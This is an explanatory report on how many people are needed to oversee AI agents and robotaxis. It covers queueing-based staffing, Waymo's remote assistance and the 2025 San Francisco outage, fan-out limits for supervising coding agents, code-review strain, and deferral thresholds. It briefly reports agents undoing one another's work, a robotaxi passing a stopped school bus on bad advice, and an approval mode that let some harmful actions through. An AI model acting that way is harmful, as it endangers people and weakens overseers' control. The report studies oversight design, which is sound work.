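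A refund request can wait for a person, but when a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) stops in an intersection because its software can't interpret the road, it blocks traffic until somebody helps. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck will make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. That protects the people nearby, but the freight is still late. To keep waits short, a company has to pay for spare staff who may at times have nothing to do.

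### The square-root rule

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a rule of thumb for the number of spare people:

staff = workload + margin × √workload

The workload is the average number of people busy, which is five at the refund desk. The company chooses the margin, and a higher one means shorter waits. With a margin of one, a workload of 25 needs 30 people and a workload of 100 needs 110. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that the extra staff should match the fluctuations in demand. When cases arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average, which is 5 when the average is 25 and 10 when it is 100. Because the fluctuations grow more slowly than the workload, a large desk needs proportionally fewer extra staff.

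The table applies the rule to six-minute cases. Its waiting times come from a formula that the Danish engineer Erlang published in 1917. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently and that handling times vary widely around their average.

| Workload | Staff on duty | Staff time spent idle | Cases that have to wait | Average wait for those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29% | 32% | 3 minutes |
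| 25 | 30 | 17% | 25% | 1.2 minutes |
| 100 | 110 | 9% | 24% | 0.6 minutes |

Keeping seven people on duty at the refund desk for ten hours takes 70 staff hours a day. If each employee works six of those hours, the desk needs about twelve employees, not the eight calculated from the average.

Simpler rules do worse. If a desk with a workload of 25 has only one spare person, more than three quarters of its cases wait, for six minutes on average. If a desk with a workload of 100 keeps 20% spare, as the smaller desk normally does, hardly any cases wait, but about 20 people are idle at any time.

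Separate desks also need more people than a combined one, since somebody at one desk can sit idle while a case waits at another. Four desks with a workload of 25 each need 120 people in total, while a single combined desk needs 110. The combined desk works only if everyone on it can take every case, so a company that trains specialists for difficult exceptions loses some of this advantage. As agents improve, desks shrink and spare capacity becomes a larger share of their staff. If the refund desk's workload falls from five to one, it still needs two people on duty.

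### When many agents meet the same problem

The square-root rule fails when cases don't arrive independently. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 96 weekdays of calls to New York City's 311 line, which handles questions and complaints about city services. Call volume varied far more than it would with independent arrivals, especially at peak hours, and the rule would have left the center short of staff. In these data, spare staff should grow roughly as the workload to the power of 0.6, rather than the rule's 0.5. With the same margin of one, a workload of 100 then needs 116 people. In the extreme case, where a common cause moves all the calls up and down together, the exponent is 1 and a large desk needs the same percentage of spare staff as a small one.

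AI agents are probably closer to that extreme than telephone callers are. Copies of one model tend to get stuck on the same cases, and they depend on the same outside systems. If the refund desk's payment provider fails for an hour, the agents may escalate all 1,000 requests from that hour instead of the usual 50. Those requests would take 100 hours of human work, so two spare people would make almost no difference.

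But the 1,000 cases may need only one decision, to hold the payments and try again when the provider recovers. Extra staff would mostly repeat that decision, so the desk would do better with software that groups identical exceptions and a person with the authority to decide for the whole group.

Small batches of cases also raise the number of people needed. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modeled a support center for driverless cars in which one request creates many tasks at once, because a computer simulates several possible futures and remote operators give instructions for each. If tasks come ten at a time, a workload that averages 25 typically fluctuates by about 12, so covering one such fluctuation takes 37 people, compared with 30 if tasks come one at a time. Even with batches, Daw and colleagues found that remote support needs far fewer people than a safety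 driver in every car.

### How much human time a Waymo ride can use

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives enough figures to calculate a limit on its use of human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the car's software sends a request when it needs information, and a person responds with advice that the software can accept or reject. Waymo calls these people remote assistance agents, but this report calls them remote assistants to avoid confusion with AI agents. They don't monitor particular cars. Waymo's reply to Senator Markey says an exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a general pool.

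In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so the calculation is:

70 people × 168 hours = 11,760 hours a week

11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides = about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride

Remote assistants therefore spend an average of less than 11 seconds per mile. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, four million miles take 200,000 hours of driving, so the assistants work at most 6% of the hours human drivers would need. Even a figure close to 6% would be a large saving.

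It probably isn't, because the calculation treats the assistants as busy every minute they are on duty. If Waymo keeps the slack given by the square-root rule, 70 people can handle enough work to keep about 62 busy, and the ceiling falls to about a minute and a half per ride. That time also has to cover work besides driving problems, such as checking whether a cabin is clean. A specialized group among the 70, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a remote assistant who repeatedly tried to wake a passenger through the car's speakers and finally called 911.

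The ceiling also doesn't show how often people help. It would allow ten 10-second answers on every ride or one half-hour emergency every 17 rides, and how well the cars drive would be very different in the two cases.

People other than the 70 remote assistants do much of the human work, and Waymo says remote assistants are a relatively small portion of the staff who support its fleet. Each Waymo depot has about 70 staff who park, charge and clean the cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. When passengers leave a door open, robotaxi companies pay gig workers to close it. Cities supply labor too. Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to the hospital.

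Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty at once, though Jalopnik also reports this as the total number it employs. Filling those posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

The fleet has since grown to over 3,800 vehicles by Jalopnik's count. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the service operates in 15 US cities and that its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. If Waymo still had 70 people on duty, each would support 54 vehicles, up from 43 in February. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that staffing would change accordingly, so the number of vehicles per person may well have risen.

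### The San Francisco power outage

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. According to the Los Angeles Times, people had to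 move more than 60 of them out of the way, and some had blocked first responders.

A daily average would not have predicted the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a full minute of somebody's time, the total would have been about 117 hours of work, while 70 people on duty around the clock would supply 1,680 hours in a day. So the backlog must have come from requests arriving close together, from cars that were stuck for much longer than a minute, or from both. Waymo doesn't say how many requests it received or how many people were on duty.

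The outage also exposed a weakness in the usual fallback, which is for a car to stop and wait for an answer. That is reasonable for one car, but when many cars stop at once, they block traffic. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. Remote assistants who take requests one car at a time may not be able to work out which cars to free first.

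Unlike refund desks, robotaxi companies can reduce the number of cases. Zoox, an Amazon-owned competitor, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer rides, bring in more people or transfer work to another center if necessary. Waymo can also move work between its four centers, which helps if one center fails but much less if the whole fleet needs help at once.

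Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars send fewer requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was small. After the outage, it began giving every car information about power failures so that the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is a group decision, like the one the refund desk needs when its payment provider fails. It seems sensible here because the rule for a dark signal is simple. But if the new instructions are wrong about some kind of intersection, every car will repeat the mistake, and fewer requests will reach the people who could notice it.

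### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to ask how often people assist their vehicles, how many vehicles each person covers and how long a vehicle waits for a response. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report his office published at the end of March 2026, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

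Waymo called its remote assistance figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because its software resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. May Mobility said that comparisons could mislead because companies don't measure assistance in a standard way. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, which doesn't show whether the total fell.

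Waymo and May Mobility's objection to raw counts has some merit. Markey's letters mention a former Waymo operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two numbers may be counts of different things. That is a reason to adopt a common definition, and the companies could still publish how many requests people answer per thousand miles and how long the answers take.

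They were more open about network delay, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and person. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Delay matters most at Tesla, which gave no figure, because its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

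Network delay is a small part of the time a car waits for advice. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time until a person begins to help. Waymo answered that a response takes "a matter of seconds" on average but gave no figure for the worst case, which the outage had tested.

Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote assistants overseas. About half work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety and security risk. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate, retrains everyone every six months and assigns the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. No federal standards cover this work. According to Markey's letters, which rely on a 2020 paper, only Florida requires remote operators to be in the country. Axios' *Senator calls for federal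 oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate and is working on legislation.

The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American license or saw outdated images, but doesn't establish either.

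A more basic problem may be that a car's software can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, but is much less able to reject a wrong answer about something it couldn't work out itself, which is often why it sent the request. Waymo's reply gives an example of the first case, a car that delays a suggested maneuver because it has detected a cyclist in the way.

Extra staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the school-bus error, because the car did get an answer. They also can't help a car that never sends a request. In July 2026 NHTSA told autonomous driving companies that some of their cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones and obstructing ambulances.

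## How many software agents one person can supervise

A robotaxi usually needs only seconds of a remote assistant's time, so one assistant can serve dozens of cars. A coding agent may need half an hour of a developer's time to check a single piece of work. Robotics researchers have a measure that covers both cases. They call it fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the time a robot can work alone before its performance drops too low, and the attention it then needs:

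fan-out = (time alone + attention) / attention

An agent that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention has a fan-out of 35 / 5 = 7, because six other agents can work while the person deals with it.

This is nearly the same as Garicano's formula, which gave a span of 33 for the refund agents that take ten minutes per request. Those agents work for 200 minutes between escalations, and each escalation takes a person six minutes, so their fan-out is 206 / 6, or about 34. Fan-out is slightly higher because it assumes that an agent stops while a person deals with its case.

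### Longer jobs and longer reviews

If the agent can work alone for two hours and still needs only five minutes of attention, its fan-out rises to 25. But two hours of work usually leaves more to check than 30 minutes does. If the review takes 20 minutes, the fan-out is 140 / 20 = 7, the same as before. Longer autonomy increases fan-out only if the attention needed grows by a smaller factor than the time the agent works alone, so knowing that agents can finish longer tasks isn't enough to work out how many of them one person can supervise.

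Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its operator would be worse off. They divide the attention a robot needs into choosing which robot to help next, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as instructions. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding each robot's situation does most to limit how many robots one person can operate at once, however capable the robots are.

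The last column of the table shows how much this could matter, assuming each additional agent adds 30 seconds to the attention every agent needs.

| Time alone | Attention | Fan-out | Fan-out if each extra agent adds 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 25 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 20 minutes | 7 | 6 |

The 30-second figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on its exact value. The largest spans shrink the most because they involve the most switching.

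Experiments with simulated robots also found a limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that users in a search task studied by Olsen and Wood got diminishing returns beyond about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected the limit to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found tasks with no such limit.

### Agents that wait for somebody to notice

The formula also assumes that a person attends to each agent as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting:

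fan-out = time alone / (attention + waiting) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. A drone might wait because the operator was busy with another one or hadn't noticed that it needed her. Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator.

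Even the most automated version lost 36%. In that version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested ways to relieve them, but its operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that a tool for managing attention may not free any of it.

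Suppose the agent with a fan-out of 7 typically sits finished for five minutes before the developer notices. The revised formula gives 30 / 10 + 1 = 4. Four is probably too low for software. A drone that nobody attends to may fly into danger, whereas a stopped coding agent mostly loses time, and a notification can tell the developer that it has stopped. She can also easily start another agent.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A developer who stays below that level can supervise about five of the seven agents.

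### Sixty-four agents on one project

Running many agents is much easier than supervising them, and reports of very high ratios of agents to people usually count the agents running rather than the agents one person can supervise. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs that he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He translated its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, each of which ran many copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At one stage 64 copies were working in parallel. He thinks a small team would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is writing about his employer's product.

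He first worked with Claude for about three hours on a guide to the translation, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When he started the full run, the agents began to undo one another's work within about two minutes. He had Claude change the workflow's instructions to forbid the commands responsible, then restarted the run. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two more looked for faults and another made corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and Claude then took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compilation errors.

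Sumner couldn't have reviewed the result line by line, because it added more than a million lines, and reading one line a second without sleeping would take over 11 days. He spent most of the project's 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading samples of their output and changing the process when he found a fault. He relied on the agents that reviewed the code and on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks.

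One person ran 64 agents, but they all worked on a single project that occupied him for most of 11 days, so his span was one if we count projects. That is still an enormous saving if his estimate is right, but it doesn't show that anyone could supervise 64 agents doing 64 unrelated jobs. He had to understand only one situation, and one correction to the instructions applied to every agent. The old program also defined what the new one should do, and its tests worked in either language, which gave him a more complete way to check the work than most jobs offer.

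### Where the developer's attention goes

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers. The interviews show what the "attention" in the formula consists of. Developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, sometimes watch it work, and review the result. The study didn't count how many agents each person supervised.

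They rarely watched the agent work. Most broke their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so a glance was enough. Small tasks are easier to review, but the agent also comes back sooner. Breaking up the work therefore lets one person supervise more agents only if it reduces the attention each task needs by a larger proportion than the time the agent works alone.

The interviews also suggest why reviews take longer than a developer might plan for. She has to understand code she didn't write, and if the agent repairs a mistake she finds, she often has to read everything again because the repair may have changed other parts. Suppose she plans for five minutes, the agent works for 30, and she reviews for ten. The task takes 15 minutes of her attention out of 45, which is a fan-out of 3. If the work then needs two repairs, each taking the agent five minutes and her another ten-minute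 review, the fan-out falls to about 2.

Developers avoided some of this with shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the results, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some may be reasonable, since good tests can be better evidence than a tired person's reading of the code. But every shortcut lets a person handle more agents by knowing less about each one's work.

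The same developer may therefore be able to supervise far more agents on some work than on other work. One interviewee read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demo prototypes. A company that measured its ratio of agents to developers on prototypes would badly underestimate the staff it needs for code that customers depend on. Agents have improved since these interviews, and people now give them longer tasks, so a glance at the result is less likely to be enough.

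### How often people and agents stop the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from late 2025 and early 2026 on many more users. The figures are Anthropic's own, about its coding agent Claude Code, and they describe how people supervise a session, not how many agents each person has.

Claude Code usually works alone only briefly. The median stretch between starting and stopping is about 45 seconds, which hardly gives the user time to turn to another agent and understand what it is doing. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If a 45-minute stretch needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10, but very few stretches are that long. These figures cover interactive sessions, so they probably leave out many agents that run unattended.

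Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The share of stretches that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. The data fit this interpretation, though people may also interrupt more because unapproved actions go wrong more often. Experienced users still leave more than 90% of stretches uninterrupted, which is consistent with the interviewees' habit of rarely watching.

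Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stops to ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and for approval (11%). Many of these stops therefore need a decision that only the user can make, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily eliminate them. People most often interrupt to supply technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

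Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If sessions and interventions stayed the same length, each person could have supervised about 1.6 times as many sessions. Anthropic does not report either length, and harder tasks may need longer interventions.

The approval figures may already be out of date, because Claude Code has an auto mode that replaces constant requests for approval. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison judged this the better solution because people tire of clicking "OK", but noted that it would not have prevented the harmful action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

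### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and developers active in a given month averaged 44 each, up from 21 in early 2025.

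AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. But the company had unusually favorable conditions, with no limits on its developers' spending on AI tools.

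The study measures output and review work, not agents per person. Its closest indication of how many agents were running is spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Part of this twentyfold rise reflects a switch from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the figure excludes. Still, pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times over the same period, so it was evidently much easier to increase AI work than finished work.

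The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. Age may explain the difference, since developers in the Microsoft interviews found old, interconnected code harder to work on with agents and reviewed changes to it more strictly. But the newer collections also used more modern technology, which may be the cause instead.

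Much of the pressure fell on code review. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

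The reviewers' own capacity changed little, though these percentages don't show it. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of them received comments, so the number with comments grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People became responsible for twice as much code but, judging by written comments, did not examine much more of it.

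The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes as a result. Either many of the earlier comments had not been preventing serious faults, or the faults that got through didn't lead to reversals. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

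## How a system decides which cases go to a person

A system can identify most authority exceptions by comparing a payment with a limit. For knowledge exceptions, it has to estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong and decide whether that likelihood justifies a person's time. Researchers call the decision to leave a case to a person "deferral."

### What it costs to ask

The standard rule for deferral comes from work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to misreading a character, rejecting it and reading it correctly. In 1970 he proved that a machine gets the best trade-off between errors and rejections by rejecting a case whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below a fixed threshold. In terms of money, a system should ask a person when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of asking.

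Suppose a wrong decision at the refund desk costs the shop $200 on average. A six-minute review costs $4 in wages. The reviewer also gets 2% of her cases wrong, which adds an expected error cost of 0.02 × $200 = $4, so asking costs $8 in total. The agent's own answer costs $200 times its chance of being wrong, which comes to $8 when that chance is 4%. The general rule is:

escalate if chance of AI error > reviewer's error rate + (review cost / error cost)

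Here the threshold is 0.02 + 4/200 = 4%. If an error costs $1,200, it falls to 2.3%, and if an error costs $40, it rises to 12%. However much an error costs, the threshold never falls below the reviewer's own error rate of 2%, because below that the agent is more reliable than she is and asking her would add mistakes. This assumes that she decides from scratch. If she starts from the agent's answer, she may do better than either would alone, or she may repeat its mistake.

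The cost of asking a person can also vary by case, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A dispute that takes 40 minutes to review costs about $27, so the threshold for escalating it is about 15%. The agent should therefore keep some long, difficult cases that it would escalate if they were quick to check.

The system only needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on, not its exact probability (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). That is still hard, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model may be wrong. The case may be ambiguous, so that the model can't work out the right answer from what it has, like the refund agent with contradictory warehouse records. More training data won't help if the records lack the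 fact that matters. Or the case may be novel, meaning that it is too different from anything in the training data, such as a claim about a kind of product that the shop has just begun to sell.

Separate software can screen requests for novelty before the agent starts, because it only has to compare them with past ones. To detect ambiguity, the system usually has to use the agent's answer and a measure of the agent's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a system depends heavily on the quality of that measure.

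### Coverage and risk

A company can also choose a threshold based on the results it would give. This approach, called selective prediction, uses coverage, the share of cases that the system settles itself, and risk, the error rate among those cases. The refund desk has a coverage of 95% and a risk of 2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed the theory in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

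As the system passes more cases to people, starting with those it is least sure of, coverage falls and risk should fall too. A manager can use a plot of risk against coverage, called the risk-coverage curve, to choose, for example, the highest coverage that keeps risk below 1%.

The curve also shows whether the agents' doubts are useful. In the invented figures below, the desk's agents would get 340 of the 10,000 daily requests wrong if they attempted them all. Of those errors, 150 are among the 500 requests they now escalate, 100 are among 1,000 warranty claims, and 90 are among the rest. The third column assumes that the agents' doubts rank all the requests correctly by risk of error. The fourth assumes that the warranty claims look as safe to the system as its easiest cases.

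| Requests that people handle | Coverage | Risk if the doubts are accurate | Risk if the warranty claims look safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 95% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,500 | 85% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 70% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

In the fourth column, people do ten times as much work at 50% coverage as at 95%, and agents are wrong just as often on the requests they still finish. A manager who saw only the first two rows couldn't tell the two situations apart. To draw the rest of the curve, the shop needs to know which answers were wrong, including those to requests the agents found easy.

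### Modeling the reviewer too

Using a single 4% threshold also assumes the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case. She may be excellent with damaged parcels but get 10% of customs disputes wrong. The formula then gives a threshold of 12% for customs disputes. If the agent has a 6% chance of error, it should handle a customs dispute itself but escalate a damaged parcel.

Learning to defer is a method of training a system to make this comparison. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it further in 2020. The training data contain the correct answer to each past case and the answer that a person gave. Training then tries to minimize the total number of mistakes:

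loss = share of cases the AI keeps and gets wrong + share of cases the person receives and gets wrong

A company can add the review cost for each case sent to the person. Because the AI learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can focus on the cases the person handles badly.

Standard training methods can't minimize this loss directly. They change the model's internal numbers in tiny steps, each in whichever direction reduces the loss. But this loss is a count of mistakes, and a tiny step hardly ever turns a wrong decision into a right one, so the count usually stays the same and doesn't show which direction to move. Researchers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls gradually as the model approaches the right decision. They have to choose it carefully, because the model that minimizes the surrogate loss may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

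Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate avoids this problem, at least with enough data and a flexible enough model. They gave the model an extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers, and the model divides a total probability of 1 among them all. The loss for each training case is:

−log(probability on the correct answer) − log(probability on "defer"), with the second term only if the person was right

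The loss is lowest when these probabilities are in proportion to how often each choice is right. In the customs dispute, the AI is right 94% of the time and the person 90%. The AI's answer gets 0.94 / 1.90 = 49.5% and "defer" gets 0.90 / 1.90 = 47.4%, so the AI keeps the case. If the person were right 98% of the time, "defer" would get 49.5% and the answer 47.5%, and the case would go to her. This example leaves out the cost of the review.

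The method is hard to apply at a refund desk. It requires the reviewer's answers to a broad range of cases, including easy ones she wouldn't normally see. It also requires retraining the language model, which a shop that rents its model from a supplier usually can't do, though later methods learn only the deferral rule and leave the model unchanged. The reviewer's error rate may also change once the system starts choosing her cases.

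### A price that rises with the queue

Chow's rule and the basic form of learning to defer assume that asking a person always costs the same. Wang and Rachev (2026) object in *Operating Imperfect AI* that this implies an unlimited supply of reviewers. When a company's review team is fixed in size, each case sent for review delays the cases behind it. Wang and Rachev add the cost of this delay, which they call the shadow price of capacity, to the review cost.

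Suppose five people are on duty at the refund desk on a busy afternoon, and 200 more cases will join the line before it clears. An extra six-minute case makes each of those customers wait about 1.2 minutes longer, or four hours in total. If an hour of waiting costs the shop $1 in goodwill, the added waiting costs $4. This raises the threshold from 4% to 6%, so the agent should keep a case with a 5% chance of error, which it would have escalated in the morning.

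Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold never falls as the backlog grows. If the AI becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall, as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They also prove that no threshold can make up for too few people. If a company's safety standard requires sending 60 cases an hour to people who can decide only 50, either the backlog grows without limit or the company breaks its standard. The proofs assume that reviewers never make mistakes.

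*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulation how much the threshold can depend on the expert's speed, with the AI and the costs held constant. When the expert could handle every question immediately, the system deferred any answer with less than an 87.5% chance of being right, and over 99% of the final answers were correct. When the expert could handle only one question in five, the average threshold fell to about 27%, and 77% of the final answers were correct. The simulated expert was always right, so real people would have produced fewer correct answers.

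A threshold that moves with the queue seems clearly better than a fixed one, but it can hide a shortage of staff. The line stays short because the agents keep more of the doubtful cases, and nobody reviews the wrong answers that result. A manager who watches only waiting times won't notice, so the shop should record the threshold as well as the length of the line, especially since a company can also raise the threshold just to meet an automation target. The threshold for authority exceptions shouldn't move, because a long line doesn't justify letting an agent pay $1,200 when its limit is $500.

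### Saving the reviewer's attention

Too many escalations may also make the reviewer less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person reviewing a coding agent's actions, such as deleting files or deploying software. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action during her first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until she catches only 20%. Out of 125 actions, the safest policy was to escalate 64%, which let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. When she could do 50 reviews before tiring, the safest escalation rate was 72%.

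No people took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. That assumption is severe, since the reviewer goes from perfect to nearly useless within 40 reviews. The percentages therefore can't guide decisions at a real review desk. But if reviewers do get worse as they handle more cases, each unnecessary escalation makes the necessary ones less safe, so sending everything to a person is not automatically the cautious choice.

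Another way to save human attention is to ask a person about only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewing of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten for up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the system added human scores for only three. With those three, the system predicted each paper's average review score about as accurately as it did with all ten human scores.

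The system asks a person about an aspect if human scores vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict and that variation affects the outcome. A large gap between the AI's scores and people's scores isn't enough. If the AI always scores originality one point too high, the system can subtract the point without asking anyone.

Tan and colleagues tested the system without live reviewers. They had a language model extract the aspect scores from existing reviews, which they admit probably made the results look better. The system also chose the same three aspects for every paper, so in practice it produced a shorter form. A shorter form could still help the refund desk. If the agent has settled everything about the coffee machine except whether the crack happened in transit, it could ask a person only about that, which might take two minutes instead of six.

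### Do language models doubt the right answers?

All these rules need some sign that an answer may be wrong. Saketos and colleagues tested a common one, asking a language model the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agree. They used small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On two sets of math problems, more agreement generally meant a better chance of being right. On a set of medical exam questions, agreement was nearly useless. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

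Agreement measures consistency, so a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer 20 times. Bigger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the test doesn't show whether agreement would reveal the rest. It does show that a signal can work on one kind of question and fail on another, so a shop has to test it on its own cases.

In the simulated deferral system, Saketos and colleagues measured each rule's extra cost relative to an ideal rule that knew the model's true accuracy at every level of agreement. For the larger model on the medical questions, a rule that treated agreement as the probability of being right had about 26 times the extra cost of their method, which learned from the expert's corrections.

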